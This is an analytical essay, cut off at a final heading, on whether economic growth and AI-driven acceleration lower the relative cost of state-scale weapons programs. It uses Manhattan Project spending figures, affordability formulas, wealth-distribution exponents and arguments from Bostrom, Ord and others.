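# Economic growth and the falling relative cost of state-scale weapons programs

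## What the Manhattan Project cost and what the argument claims

The Manhattan Project was the secret US program that built the first atomic bombs. It ran from 1942 to 1946, tested a device in July 1945 and supplied the two bombs that American aircraft dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki that August. It is the standard example of a state-scale program, meaning one that only a national government could afford on the first attempt.

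Writers on catastrophic risk have asked how economic growth affects who can afford state-scale weapons programs. If budgets grow while the price of the work falls, a project that once strained a great power could become affordable for a firm, later for a small group, and eventually for one person. The argument concerns a program's relative cost, which is its price divided by the budget of the actor who would pay. Artificial intelligence might speed up both changes at once by raising incomes and making skilled work cheaper. Opponents answer that a richer world also buys more defense and monitoring. Much of the dispute is about what "cost" means, and accounts of the Manhattan Project show how hard the word is to define.

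### What the project cost at the time

Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project*, part of a study of American nuclear spending completed in 1998, puts the project's cost at $1.89 billion through the end of 1945, not adjusted for inflation. Oak Ridge, the Tennessee complex that produced uranium for bombs, cost $1.19 billion, or 63% of the total. Hanford, the plutonium works in Washington State, cost $390 million, or 21%. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the weapons, cost $74 million, or about 4%. Other research and development took another 4%, and the rest went to materials, overhead and some backup plants.

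In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013), a historian of nuclear secrecy, concludes from these figures that the project was more a feat of industrial production than of research, contrary to the usual story of brilliant physicists in the desert. He estimates that about 80% of the money went to the plants that made the bomb material, and that nearly three-quarters of all spending was for building and equipping sites rather than running them. On his account, Germany was not far behind in its scientific understanding but never came close to the industrial stage. The division of spending matters for any forecast about AI, because a technology that lowered only the cost of research and design would have affected about 8% of the total.

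The Manhattan Project cost far more than planned. The Congressional Research Service, in *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (2009), puts the original estimate at about $148 million for 1942 to 1944 and the final cost at $2.2 billion for 1942 to 1946. Monthly accounts from Hewlett and Anderson's official history, which a reader posted beneath Wellerstein's *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (2013), show that spending passed the original estimate in September 1943, almost two years before the first test. The War Department could continue because the leaders of Congress gave it nearly unlimited funding early in 1944. An actor who had raised only the original estimate would have run out of money with the plants half-built and no weapon.

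The workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944. That number understates how many people the project needed, because monthly turnover among construction workers averaged 20% at Hanford and 17% at Oak Ridge. Wellerstein reads about 610,000 hires through 1946 off a chart in a once-secret personnel report, and estimates that some 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by August 1945. That estimate is rough because it assumes an average turnover rate. It would mean that about one American in 250 worked on the project. Los Alamos employed a couple of thousand people at most at any one time.

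The Manhattan Project reached 0.4% of gross domestic product and 1% of federal spending in its most expensive year, according to the Congressional Research Service. A note to its table gives that year as 1946, which looks like a mistake. The monthly accounts show $939 million spent in 1944, which fits the 0.4% figure. They show only $281 million in 1946, which would be 0.4% of an economy of about $70 billion, far smaller than the American economy was.

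### Three ways of converting the sum

Adjusting for consumer prices gives the lowest estimate of the Manhattan Project's cost in current dollars. The consumer price index rose nineteenfold, from 17.6 in 1944 (reproduced in US Inflation Calculator's *Consumer Price Index and Annual Percent Changes from 1913 to 2008*) to 337.5 in October 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Consumer Price Index*, 2026). Converting each year's spending separately turns the $2.19 billion spent in 1942–46 into about $41 billion.

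Converting by wages, which means estimating what it would cost to hire the same amount of labor, gives a range of about $51 billion to $101 billion. This is much less certain than the price-index figure but clearly above it. Wellerstein used production workers' pay to convert the spending through 1945 to $30 billion in 2012 dollars. Applying his multiple to the whole project, and assuming that pay has at least kept up with prices since 2012, gives a total of at least about $51 billion. The upper bound comes from *What was $50 from 1940 Worth Today?*, a page on MeasuringWorth, a site that converts historical sums. It equates a 1940 dollar with about 58 of today's dollars, measured by workers' compensation. Because pay rose at least as fast as prices between 1940 and 1944, a 1944 dollar equals at most about 46 of today's dollars, which puts the project at $101 billion or less.

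Measuring the project's cost as a share of economic output gives the largest figure. The project took 0.4% of American output in its peak year. In *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, Berg and Ho (2025) applied that share to the American economy of 2025 and got about $122 billion for one year. The peak year accounted for 43% of the project's spending, so if output was roughly level over the project's life, the whole project comes to about $285 billion by the same measure.

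The three answers differ because each compares the cost with something different. *Explaining the Measures of Worth*, from MeasuringWorth, describes a price index as comparing a sum with the cost of a bundle of goods, a labor measure as comparing it with a wage or an average income, and a share measure as comparing it with the economy's total output. Workers produce far more per hour today than they did in 1944, so wages have risen faster than prices. There are also far more workers, so total output has risen faster than wages. In MeasuringWorth's example, $50 in 1940 is worth about $1,165 now by consumer prices, $2,904 by workers' compensation and $15,278 by share of output.

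None of the three figures is simply the right one, but the gap between them is informative for the argument about growth. The first two approximate what it would cost to repeat the program with the methods of the 1940s. The third, the share of output, measures what the original burden would be in an economy of today's size. Dividing the third figure by each of the first two shows that the project's cost relative to the American economy has fallen between threefold and sevenfold since 1944, even without any improvement in how bombs are built. Private budgets have grown too. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* mentions investment commitments of $500 billion for AI, such as OpenAI's Stargate data-center project. Adjusted for consumer prices, the Manhattan Project cost about a twelfth of that.

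Published figures for the project's cost use the dollars of different years and cover different spans of spending. Two of the best known differ in both respects, although the numbers are close. Schwartz, in *The Costs of U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, gives $21.6 billion in 1996 dollars, leaving out 1946, and the Congressional Research Service gives $22 billion in 2008 dollars, including 1946. The last column of the table converts each published figure to October 2026 dollars using consumer prices.

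| Published figure | Source | Spending covered | Price base | October 2026 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.89 billion | Brookings | through December 1945 | dollars of the day | $36 billion |
| $2.2 billion | Congressional Research Service | 1942–46 | dollars of the day | $41 billion |
| $20 billion | Brookings | through August 1945, with early research from 1940 | 1996 | $43 billion |
| $21.6 billion | Schwartz; Brookings | through December 1945 | 1996 | $46 billion |
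| $22 billion | Congressional Research Service | 1942–46 | 2008 | $34 billion |
| $30 billion | Wellerstein | through December 1945 | 2012, by production workers' pay | $44 billion |

The estimates range from $34 billion to $46 billion mostly because they use different methods. Schwartz, for instance, generally relies on the Defense Department's price series, which gives a multiplier of 11.4 for the Manhattan Project between 1944 and 1996, while consumer prices rose by a factor of 8.9. Brookings also treats all the spending as if it had occurred in 1944, because no one seems to know what each site cost in each year.

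### The argument in five premises

Stated in full, the argument that growth brings such programs within wider reach needs five premises.

1. Growth raises budgets. As output grows, firms, groups and individuals have more to spend.
2. Progress lowers the program's price. Labor, equipment and knowledge become cheaper, so a program with the same outcome costs less than it did the first time.
3. Money is what keeps others out. The price is the binding constraint, the one obstacle whose removal would let an actor succeed, as opposed to an obstacle that others would replace.
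4. Some of the newly able would try. Among the able actors, those whose budget covers the price, at least a few would want to build the weapon and would go ahead.
5. Defense and monitoring do not keep pace. The means of detecting, stopping or surviving such attempts grow more slowly than the attempts.

The conclusion is that the annual chance of a catastrophe, called the hazard rate in the literature, rises as the world grows richer. Premises 1 and 2 can partly substitute for each other, since relative cost falls if either the budget grows or the price drops. The argument needs all three of the remaining premises. If something other than money stops a would-be builder, a larger budget changes little. If nobody who can afford the weapon wants it, growth in their number does no harm, and if defenders improve quickly enough, the attempts fail.

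The first premise is modest if it means only that economies grow, as they have for two centuries. AI makes it more urgent. Economists who study AI call growth in world output of 30% a year or more "explosive", and researchers at Epoch AI report that, after working with an economic model called GATE, they think such growth is possible in a wider range of scenarios than they did before. Their view deserves some caution, because the same model implies that the best level of investment in AI for 2025 would have been $25 trillion, most of a year's US output.

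The number of actors able to afford a state-scale weapons program depends on whose budgets rise as well as on how fast the economy grows. If governments and a handful of firms captured all the gains from even very fast growth, hardly any more actors could afford one.

The price in premise 2 is also the price of a first attempt, made under wartime pressure. The Manhattan Project's managers paid for more than one route to the bomb because they did not know which would work. A later program can avoid some of that expense, which lowers the price even without growth or AI. It would still have to buy steel, concrete and electricity, which accounted for much of the project's spending.

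### Where the idea comes from

The worry that mass destruction might pass from states to individuals is older than the debate about AI and growth. Its best-known early statement is "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", an essay that Bill Joy, a computer scientist and co-founder of Sun Microsystems, published in *Wired* in 2000. Joy wrote that twentieth-century weapons had required rare materials and large facilities, but he expected genetics, nanotechnology and robotics to put mass destruction within reach of small groups, because knowledge alone would be enough to use them. This is an extreme form of the falling price (premise 2). He assumes that some people would try to cause such destruction and doubts that any defense could arrive in time, so he recommends giving up certain lines of research. His argument does not rely on growing budgets or treat money as the barrier.

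The astronomer Martin Rees took up the theme in *Our Final Century* (2003), published in the United States as *Our Final Hour*. He gave civilization no better than even odds of reaching the end of the century without a severe setback. Rees relies most on premise 4. He argues that when many thousands of people have a technique, one of them with a grievance, or with the outlook of someone who writes computer viruses, is enough to cause a disaster. He also asserts that biotechnology is bringing the means to do this within reach. He leaves open whether intrusive surveillance could contain the danger, and he says little about incomes.

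The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the most careful version of the argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), where he compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white, or useful, and some have been gray, or mixed in their effects. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Bostrom's hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless the world has moved far enough out of what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition.

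That condition has three features. States cannot watch and intercept people reliably enough to stop every individual or small group from doing something that almost everyone abhors. There is no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially where vital security interests are at stake. And people's motives vary widely. Many actors pursue their own interest, and a few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom defines devastation as an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts longer than a decade.

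Bostrom illustrates the hypothesis with an invented history he calls "easy nukes". In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard could try to keep the secret, but he would have to tell colleagues why they should stay silent, and others would discover it anyway. Governments might ban nuclear physics, then ban glass, and then search homes. Even in the optimistic version, Bostrom expects many cities to be lost. He says we were lucky that nuclear bombs turned out to be hard to make.

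How easy a weapon can be to make before it threatens civilization depends on how much damage it can do. Bostrom considers a world where five semi-skilled people need a year to produce one bulky weapon of a few kilotons, and he thinks this might fall short of a civilizational vulnerability, since most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead spend the year making a biological agent that could kill billions from one release, he thinks civilization would probably not last more than a few years in its present condition. The growth argument cannot treat all state-scale programs alike, because a fall in relative cost that would be tolerable for one weapon could be fatal for another.

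Of the five premises, Bostrom asserts the fourth most firmly. He argues that in a large enough population, some small fraction would choose almost any destructive act, and notes that the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons. He is less certain about premise 2. His hypothesis supposes that progress may yield something cheap and terrible, and he calls its truth an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He does not separate money from other obstacles. He writes that fissile material is "very difficult and expensive to produce", but the growth argument depends on which of the two was the main obstacle. He makes premise 5 depend on politics. The world could stabilize if states acquired much stronger powers of preventive policing and global governance, and he even estimates what universal monitoring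 would cost. His definition of the hypothesis does not mention growing budgets. In "easy nukes", a fact of physics removes the barrier overnight, whereas in the growth argument it erodes over years, which would leave more time to notice.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, a philosopher who worked alongside Bostrom at Oxford, estimated the risk of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in six, and the part due to engineered pandemics at about one in thirty. These are his own judgments, not the output of a model. Ord asserts premise 2 for biotechnology, citing techniques that went from the frontier of research to use by talented students within a couple of years. He thinks very few people want to destroy humanity, but accepts that a larger pool of capable people is more likely to include a malicious one. He complains that the world spends more on ice cream than on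 keeping its own technologies from destroying it, but he regards this neglect as a choice that humanity could reverse, and he is the most hopeful of the four about defense.

All four writers claim some version of the falling price, and all four expect that someone would try, but only Joy treats the failure of defense as more or less settled. None of them makes much use of rising budgets. Premise 1 comes from the economics of growth, and joining it to the rest of the argument is the newer step. That step also invites objections from economists who study growth, because they have their own views on what rich societies buy.

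### The rival view

On the rival view, growth is a reason to expect more safety. It raises every budget, and the defender's is by far the largest. If a terrorist group and a treasury both become ten times richer, the treasury keeps its proportional lead and gains far more in absolute terms. Progress lowers the price of sensors, analysis, vaccines and intelligence work as well as weapons, and defenders can work openly and at scale while an illicit program has to stay small and hidden. Richer people also want more protection. As people consume more, an extra dollar of consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more, so a society that grows richer should give up a rising share of its consumption to cut the same risk. Faster growth may also shorten the period in which the world can build terrible weapons but cannot yet afford good protection. Bostrom accepts that a vulnerability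 closes once preventing unacceptable damage becomes reasonably affordable. The record since 1945 supports this view. The cost of a Manhattan Project has fallen severalfold relative to the American economy, yet by Bostrom's count only nine states have nuclear weapons and no non-state group is believed ever to have had one.

The record is weaker support than it looks, because it fits two explanations. Defense and treaties may have kept the number low, or the obstacle may never have been mainly money. In the second case, the growth argument fails for nuclear weapons at premise 3 but could still hold for a weapon that needs less industry. The claim about what rich people want is also open to doubt. On Epoch AI's podcast *Epoch After Hours*, the economist Philip Trammell points out that growth brings new goods as well as more of the old ones. If the new goods are attractive enough, people may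 become less willing to give up consumption for safety as they grow richer.

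## Relative cost: a program's price against an actor's budget

Relative cost is the ratio C/B, where C is a program's price and B is the budget of the actor who would pay for it. An actor can afford the program once the ratio falls to 1 or below. Both amounts must be in the same year's money so that general inflation doesn't affect the ratio.

The budget B is everything the actor could put into this one program over the years it lasts, which for most people and firms is far less than their wealth or turnover. The cost C has to include overruns as well as planned spending. The Manhattan Project, for example, cost about fifteen times its first estimate. An actor that reaches a ratio of 1 on paper may therefore still be far short of the money it needs.

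### How long until an actor can pay

Suppose the budget grows at a steady rate and the price falls at a steady rate. After t years the budget is B·e^(gt) and the price is C·e^(−dt). Here g and d are log rates, which are slightly different from ordinary percentages: growth of 2% a year means g = ln 1.02, or about 0.0198, and a price that falls 10% a year means d = −ln 0.9, or about 0.105. The actor can pay when the two sums are equal. Setting them equal and taking logarithms gives

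t = ln(C/B) / (g + d)

The table applies this to an illustrative $40 billion program, close to what the Manhattan Project cost in today's consumer prices, and shows the wait in years.

| Budget today | C/B | 2% growth, steady price | 2% growth, price falls 10% a year | 30% growth, steady price | 30% growth, price falls 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm, $10 billion | 4 | 70 | 11 | 5 | 4 |
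| Group, $100 million | 400 | 303 | 48 | 23 | 16 |
| Person, $100,000 | 400,000 | 651 | 103 | 49 | 35 |

At ordinary growth rates, a falling price shortens the wait far more than growth does. A price that drops 10% a year cuts the group's wait from 303 years to 48, when its budget and the program's price are both about $258 million. Growth accounts for only about a sixth of the rate at which the gap between them closes. Budgets would have to grow by about 11% a year to contribute as much as the falling price. At 30%, the threshold for explosive growth, growth contributes more, but the falling price still cuts the person's wait from 49 years to 35.

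The estimates of long waits are not very reliable. For the person to be able to afford the program after 103 years, its price would have to fall steadily, without ever stalling, to about $770,000, or about 1/50,000 of today's price. Parts of the price may not fall, since some costs rise with wages, and a program made up mostly of such costs would have a negative d. If its price rose as fast as the actor's budget, g + d would be zero and the actor would never be able to afford it.

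Uncertainty about the starting price, C, matters less, because the wait depends on the logarithm of C. Raising C from $40 billion to $100 billion, roughly the top of the range for repeating the project at today's wages, adds 46 years to every wait at 2% growth if the price holds steady, about seven years if the price falls 10% a year, and two and a half years in the fastest case.

People who expect very fast growth tend to count in doublings instead of years. The program's relative cost must halve about nine times for the group to afford it, and about nineteen times for the person. *By default capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes a similar calculation for charity. After sixteen doublings of American billionaires' wealth, roughly a 70,000-fold rise, 1% of it could pay for the equivalent of $500,000 for everyone on Earth. Those doublings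 would not take long if the economy doubled every few months. If budgets doubled every six months, the person with $100,000 could pay for a $40 billion program in a little over nine years. This assumes the person's budget keeps up with the economy, which it might not.

This calculation predates the debate about AI. In *Interstellar Transport* (1968), the physicist Freeman Dyson asked when anyone would build a starship that cost $100 billion, when the gross national product of the United States was only a few times that. If the economy grew at 4% a year, it would be a thousand times larger in about 200 years, and the ship would then seem as cheap as a $100 million ship did in 1968. That was about the price of a Saturn V moon rocket, and the United States was already building a fleet of them. Dyson held the ship's price constant, so the fall in its relative cost came entirely from economic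 growth. At 2% growth, the same thousandfold rise would take about 350 years.

Centauri Dreams' *Costs of an Interstellar Probe* (2010) describes a later version by the physicist Richard Obousy, who called a starship affordable once it cost no more than 1% of the builder's gross domestic product. If the American economy started at $14.6 trillion and grew 2% a year, a $650 billion ship would become affordable in 2085. If the limit were all of American output instead of 1%, the ship would already have been affordable in 2010. The date therefore depends on the choice of 1%, and any forecast about weapons programs has to make the same kind of choice when it sets B.

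### How many actors can pay

The formula applies to one actor at a time. The growth argument also depends on how many actors could attempt a program, because that number affects the chance that at least one does.

Budgets are very unequal, and economists usually describe the top of the distribution with a Pareto tail. Above some threshold, the number of actors with a budget larger than B is proportional to B^(−a), where a lower a means a larger share of very large budgets. The number of actors who can pay a price C is therefore proportional to C^(−a), so halving the price multiplies that number by 2^a. Doubling every budget has the same effect.

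Each halving of relative cost doubles the number of able actors if a = 1 and multiplies it by 2.8 if a = 1.5. A 400-fold drop multiplies the number by 400 and 8,000 respectively. The number grows at the log rate a(g + d). With 2% growth and a steady price, it doubles every 35 years if a = 1 and every 23 years if a = 1.5. If the price also falls 10% a year, the number doubles in about five and a half years if a = 1 and just under four if a = 1.5.

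Measured values of a for personal wealth mostly lie between these two cases. *Top Wealth Is Distributed Weibull, Not Pareto* (Teulings and Toussaint, 2025) gives the average logarithm of billionaires' wealth, in multiples of the $1 billion threshold, as 0.896 worldwide on the Forbes lists from 2001 to 2021. The standard estimate of a is 1 divided by this average, or about 1.12. *Tax Migration as Social Contagion* (2026) puts a at about 1.30 for Norway's 400 richest people, with no visible trend between 2011 and 2025. Sinha's *Evidence for Power-law tail of the Wealth Distribution in India* reports lower values, from 0.81 to 0.92, for the richest Indians between 2002 and 2004.

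For firms, a is close to 1, a regularity known as Zipf's law. This means that the number of firms larger than a given size is inversely proportional to that size (*Theory of Zipf's Law and of General Power Law Distributions*, 2008). *Zipf's law in the distribution of Brazilian firm size* (2024) reports a good fit in a sample of 44 countries, but also cites tests on the revenue of Brazilian firms that favored more general distributions. *The Social Architecture of Capitalism* cites census data on American firms that followed Zipf's law every year from 1988 to 1997, even as individual firms came and went. It also reports that firms in the G7 countries followed a power law, but with an exponent that was only sometimes 1. These studies often measure size by employees or sales, and a firm with twice the staff does not necessarily have twice the money to spare. The exponent for terrorist groups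 and sects is unknown because they do not publish accounts.

The exponent also depends on whether the actor would be spending income from capital or from work. *Capital and Labor Income Pareto Exponents in the United States, 1916-2019* (2022) cites a survey of 52 countries in which the median exponent was 1.46 for income from capital and 3.35 for income from work, and says both are probably too high because rich households underreport their income. With an exponent of 3.35, halving the price multiplies the number of actors who can afford the program by about ten. Far more people earn moderately large salaries than huge ones, so if the price fell into the range of salaries, the number of people able to pay it would grow very fast.

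A serious objection to the whole method is that top wealth may not follow a Pareto tail. An exponent below 1, such as Sinha's for India, implies that the average fortune is infinite. Teulings and Toussaint tested the Pareto shape using a ratio of averages that should equal 1 under a Pareto distribution. The ratio was about 0.86 for the world, and they rejected Pareto for every region and year with enough billionaires. Relative to ordinary billionaires, there are fewer people at the very top than a Pareto tail predicts. A Weibull distribution, whose tail thins out faster and faster, fits better, and they found the same for American firms. *Was Pareto right?* (2023) calls the evidence for power laws in wealth mixed.

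Forbes listed 1,325 billionaires in an average year of the study, and a Pareto tail with a = 1.12 implies that about 22 of them had $40 billion or more. The true number would be lower under a Weibull distribution, but each halving of the price would multiply it by more than the Pareto figure of 2.2, because the number of people rises more steeply as such an extreme threshold falls. A Pareto count therefore tends to overstate how many people could pay for the most expensive programs today and to understate how fast their number would rise as prices fall. It also fails at low prices, because the tail describes only the rich and the number of people able to pay cannot exceed the population.

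The number of able actors rises smoothly in a count of this kind. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (Clancy 2023) instead models the danger from engineered viruses as a single jump in annual risk, which happens when science reaches the point where many more actors could design such a virus. A smooth count can also look like a jump in hindsight if prices fall fast enough. If the price of a program fell 90% in one year, the number of able actors would rise between 10-fold and 32-fold for values of a from 1 to 1.5.

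### Absolute cost, damage per dollar and keeping up with a rival

Absolute cost is C, the program's price. Dyson's starship still costs $100 billion after two centuries of growth, and only its relative cost falls. The distinction matters because a lower price helps everybody, including people whose incomes have stood still, while growth helps only those whose budgets rise. Two forecasts could therefore agree on the average relative cost in 2050 but disagree about which actors could pay.

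Cost per unit of damage is a weapon's price divided by the harm it can do, and it can fall while relative cost stays the same. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the destructive power of the world's explosives rose ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s, through the invention and mass production of nuclear weapons, yet no individual came to own one. Cost per unit of damage also falls sharply after the first weapon. Most of the Manhattan Project's money went to sites that could keep producing material for more bombs. A small group that wants a single weapon still has to pay the full cost of making the first one.

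In Bostrom's trade-off between ease and destructiveness, large numbers of attackers can make up for a weaker weapon. If people could make city-destroying bombs at home, hundreds of them with one bomb each could devastate a civilization, but one person could hardly do so, because they would have to deliver bombs to hundreds of cities.

Suppose that a fixed share of able actors strike once and that each strike does damage D. Under the Pareto count, total damage is then proportional to D × C^(−a), where C is the weapon's price. If a = 1, this is damage per dollar, so halving both the price and the destructiveness of a weapon leaves the expected total unchanged. If a = 1.5, the same change raises total damage about 1.4-fold, because the number of able actors rises 2.8-fold while the damage from each strike halves. This calculation doesn't work for a weapon that could kill billions in one release,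 because a single user would be enough to cause that harm.

Everything so far assumes a program whose result doesn't depend on what others do. A bomb like those of 1945 would still wreck a city today. Matching a rival state is different, because the rival's forces change too. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years after Hiroshima, but that did not put it level for long, and Bostrom notes that the two superpowers' arsenals peaked at 70,000 warheads in 1986. A large arsenal was not enough for stability, either. Nuclear strategists generally think stability came only in the mid-1960s, once each side had forces that could survive a first strike, especially missile submarines. A government that spent the Manhattan Project's budget in 1986 to reproduce its results would have had a couple of bombs, too few to match either superpower.

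Let M be what the rival spends, and suppose that it grows at the log rate r. To match that spending, an actor has to wait

t = ln(M/B) / (g − r)

Falling prices don't help an actor match a rival's spending, because the rival buys at the lower prices too. Growth that both sides share doesn't help either. A group with $100 million will never match a rival's $40 billion if both budgets grow at the same rate, whether that is 2% or 30% a year. If its own budget grows at 5% and the rival's at 2%, it catches up in about 207 years. Shared growth does bring the group steadily closer to a spending target that stays fixed.

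Confusing the two leads to the mistaken belief that a group needs a superpower's budget to destroy a city, or that a firm that could afford the program of 1945 could match a state. A target that starts out fixed can also change. If defenders spend more as they grow richer, and attackers have to spend more to get through, then C rises with the defender's budget, and d may turn negative even while every component of the weapon becomes cheaper.

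### Growth that comes only from more people

If world output doubles because the population doubles, while income per head stays the same, the program's cost halves relative to total output, the measure Dyson and Obousy used. A person with $100,000 is no closer to paying for it, but the state is, because it has twice as many taxpayers. So g in the formula has to be the growth rate of the actor's budget, not that of the economy.

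If population doubles while income per head stays the same, the number of individuals who can afford a program also doubles, because there are twice as many people at every level of wealth. If income per head doubled instead, the number would rise by a factor of 2^a, where a is the Pareto exponent of the wealth distribution. This factor is 2 if a = 1 and about 2.8 if a = 1.5. The largest private budget also rises with population, because a larger population contains more extreme fortunes. With a Pareto tail, doubling the population raises the typical largest fortune by a factor of 2^(1/a), which is 2 if a = 1 and about 1.6 if a = 1.5.

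The number of billionaires offers a rough check, because the $1 billion threshold works like a program's fixed price. *Why Has the Number of Billionaires Increased So Much?* (Teulings and Toussaint, 2024) reports that the number of billionaires per head of world population more than quadrupled after 2001. The rate rose about 40-fold in China and 25-fold in India. In the paper's fitted model, rising output per head accounts for about 70% of the predicted increase. Some of this is inflation, because the paper adjusts neither the threshold nor output for rising prices.

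The same model also predicts that more populous regions have fatter tails at the top of the wealth distribution, and the data support this. Teulings and Toussaint suggest that a bigger market lets the most successful firms grow larger, which makes their owners richer. If that is right, doubling the population would somewhat more than double the number of people able to pay for a very expensive program, even if the average person were no richer.

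### Money that an actor could raise but not spend unnoticed

A firm might be able to raise $100 billion but spend only $1 billion on a forbidden program before a government noticed and stopped it. For that firm, the $40 billion program has a relative cost of 0.4, so the firm counts as able by definition, even though it would be stopped before it could finish.

One solution is to redefine B as the amount the actor can spend unnoticed. The firm's ratio is then 40, and its growth shortens the wait only if it also gets better at hiding its spending. If the price falls 10% a year, the wait is 35 years whether the firm grows at 2% or 30%.

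But this redefinition muddles the argument. How much an actor can spend unnoticed depends on how closely governments watch, and limited preventive policing is already part of Bostrom's semi-anarchic default condition. If B also depended on policing, we couldn't tell whether an actor could afford a program because it was wealthy or because policing was lax. It is better to define B as money alone and treat detection as a separate obstacle. The added cost of secrecy belongs in C.

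On this definition, the number of able actors is an upper limit on the number who could succeed, and the gap between the two is widest where economic growth is the main reason programs have become affordable. Growth makes a program affordable without making it smaller. The Manhattan Project employed hundreds of thousands of people, and a wartime government could keep it secret. A private builder using the same methods would have to hire on a similar scale without a state to help conceal the work. A falling price, by contrast, often means fewer workers and less equipment, so it can make a program easier to hide as well as easier to afford.

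Monitoring can also tighten without changing a program's price or an actor's budget. Bostrom suggests that a few closely watched companies could provide DNA synthesis as a service, so that not everyone could buy a machine. Customers would then find it much harder to use the service for a weapon without anyone noticing.

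## How much AI could raise growth, and whose budgets would rise

At ordinary growth rates, a falling price makes a weapons program affordable far sooner than a rising budget does. Rising budgets therefore matter to the argument mainly if growth becomes much faster than in the past. The usual argument that AI could speed up growth this much concerns the supply of workers.

### Why growth speeds up when investment can add workers

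Economists often write output as Y = A·L^α·K^(1−α), where L is the number of workers, K is the stock of machines and buildings, A is the level of technology, and α is about 0.7. Investment adds to K but not to L, because a society cannot buy more people. Doubling K with the same workforce raises output by only 23%, since 2^0.3 is about 1.23. Wear and tear doubles too, so eventually all investment goes into replacing old machines and buildings. After that, only better technology or a larger population can keep output growing.

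If AI systems and robots could do any job a person can, investment would add to labor (L) as well as capital (K). Doubling both would double output, and with it the money available for investment, so growth would continue at a steady rate even if technology did not improve. That rate would depend on how much society saves and what a machine worker costs.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, worked out how cheap the machine worker would have to be. Their version of the 30% threshold compares world output with its highest level in any earlier year, so a rebound from a disaster does not count. Using figures for the American economy, they found that growth passes 30% a year if

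c ≤ s^(10/7) × $150,000

where c is the cost of building an AI system that does one worker's job and s is the share of output that society saves. They put c at about $15,000, from hardware prices at the time and a best guess at how much computation a human brain performs. A saving rate of 20% is then enough, and Western countries have saved that much in the past.

The result depends heavily on the guess about the brain's computing power. If the true figure is ten times higher, which is within the cited range, c rises to $150,000 and society would have to save its entire output to grow by 30% a year. With 20% saving, the same model gives growth of about 6%. Hardware prices were halving about every two and a half years, which would close a tenfold gap in just over eight years. But the calculation leaves out the cost of robots and assumes that a rush to buy chips would not raise their price.

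Better technology would make growth accelerate. Doubling the machines and the machine workers doubles output directly, and the extra output also pays for research that raises A, so output more than doubles. New ideas get harder to find, which weakens this effect. But Erdil and Besiroglu calculate from an estimate for the United States that growth would still accelerate if doubling the physical inputs multiplied output by only a little more than 1.6.

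Trammell and Korinek's literature review concludes that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, while automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it. The physical side of the process, in which robots, factories and power plants build more of themselves, is often called the industrial explosion. The 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* suggests that such an economy might double every few months, by analogy with organisms that copy themselves in days. By comparison, growth of 30% a year doubles output in 2.6 years. The analogy is loose because insects find their food ready-made, while factories need mines, refineries and power lines that also have to be expanded.

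Computers have improved for decades without any such acceleration. Shulman's explanation is that they could do only a small share of the economy's tasks, so doubling the world's computing power raised the industry's revenue by only about a fifth of a doubling. He expects revenue to rise by closer to a full doubling, or more, as AI becomes able to replace people in all kinds of work. Past growth is therefore weak evidence either for or against his view.

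### One person's share of the sunlight

Shulman also estimates how much skilled labor a mature machine economy could supply per person. About 2 × 10^17 watts of sunlight reach the top of the atmosphere. Capturing 5% to 10% of it would give each person on Earth about a million watts. A human brain runs on 20 watts, so a million watts could run 50,000 "brain-equivalents", each working all 8,760 hours of the year. At $100 an hour, a wage that millions of Americans exceed, he values their work at more than $50 billion a year per person.

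He rounds up from $43.8 billion. Both the rounded and exact figures exceed the Manhattan Project's cost of roughly $41 billion in today's consumer prices, and the sum would recur every year. Repeating the project at today's wages would take 14 to 28 months of the person's share.

The calculation assumes that computers become as energy-efficient as brains. An H100, the data-center chip that Shulman considers roughly comparable to a brain in computing power, draws up to 700 watts. At the H100's efficiency, a million watts would run about 1,400 brain-equivalents, worth about $1.25 billion a year. The calculation also assumes that energy use rises about a thousandfold, which would take 26 years even if it grew by 30% a year. It also divides the sunlight equally among everyone alive, although the energy from solar panels would belong to their owners.

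The $100 hourly wage is the most doubtful part of Shulman's calculation. For eight billion people, $43.8 billion each comes to about three million times the current output of the world economy, so nobody could earn that much at those prices. Employers pay $100 an hour because skilled people are scarce. With 50,000 brain-equivalents for every human, competition would push the price of an hour's work down toward the cost of the hardware and electricity. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, a year's electricity for the whole million watts costs less than $900,000, or about one fifty-thousandth of Shulman's figure. He describes the same effect on the value of arithmetic, which clerks once did for a living. Machines now do billions of times as much of it, but that work is not worth a billion times the clerks' wages.

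The person would still be very powerful, because they could set the 50,000 minds to work on a program directly. The minds would work as many hours as about 219,000 full-time workers, more than the 125,310 people who worked on the Manhattan Project at its peak. But these are hours of thinking, and most of the wartime workforce built and ran plants. If the person used the power for robots instead, Shulman estimates it could run 10,000 human-sized ones, which could work as many hours as about 44,000 full-time workers.

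The calculation therefore measures a quantity of labor. Converting it into a relative cost requires using the same wages for the budget and the program's price. Valuing the person's share at $100 an hour while pricing the program's labor at a fraction of a cent would count the same gain twice. The owners of land and ore, however, could charge more as everyone else's machines multiplied.

### The case for modest growth

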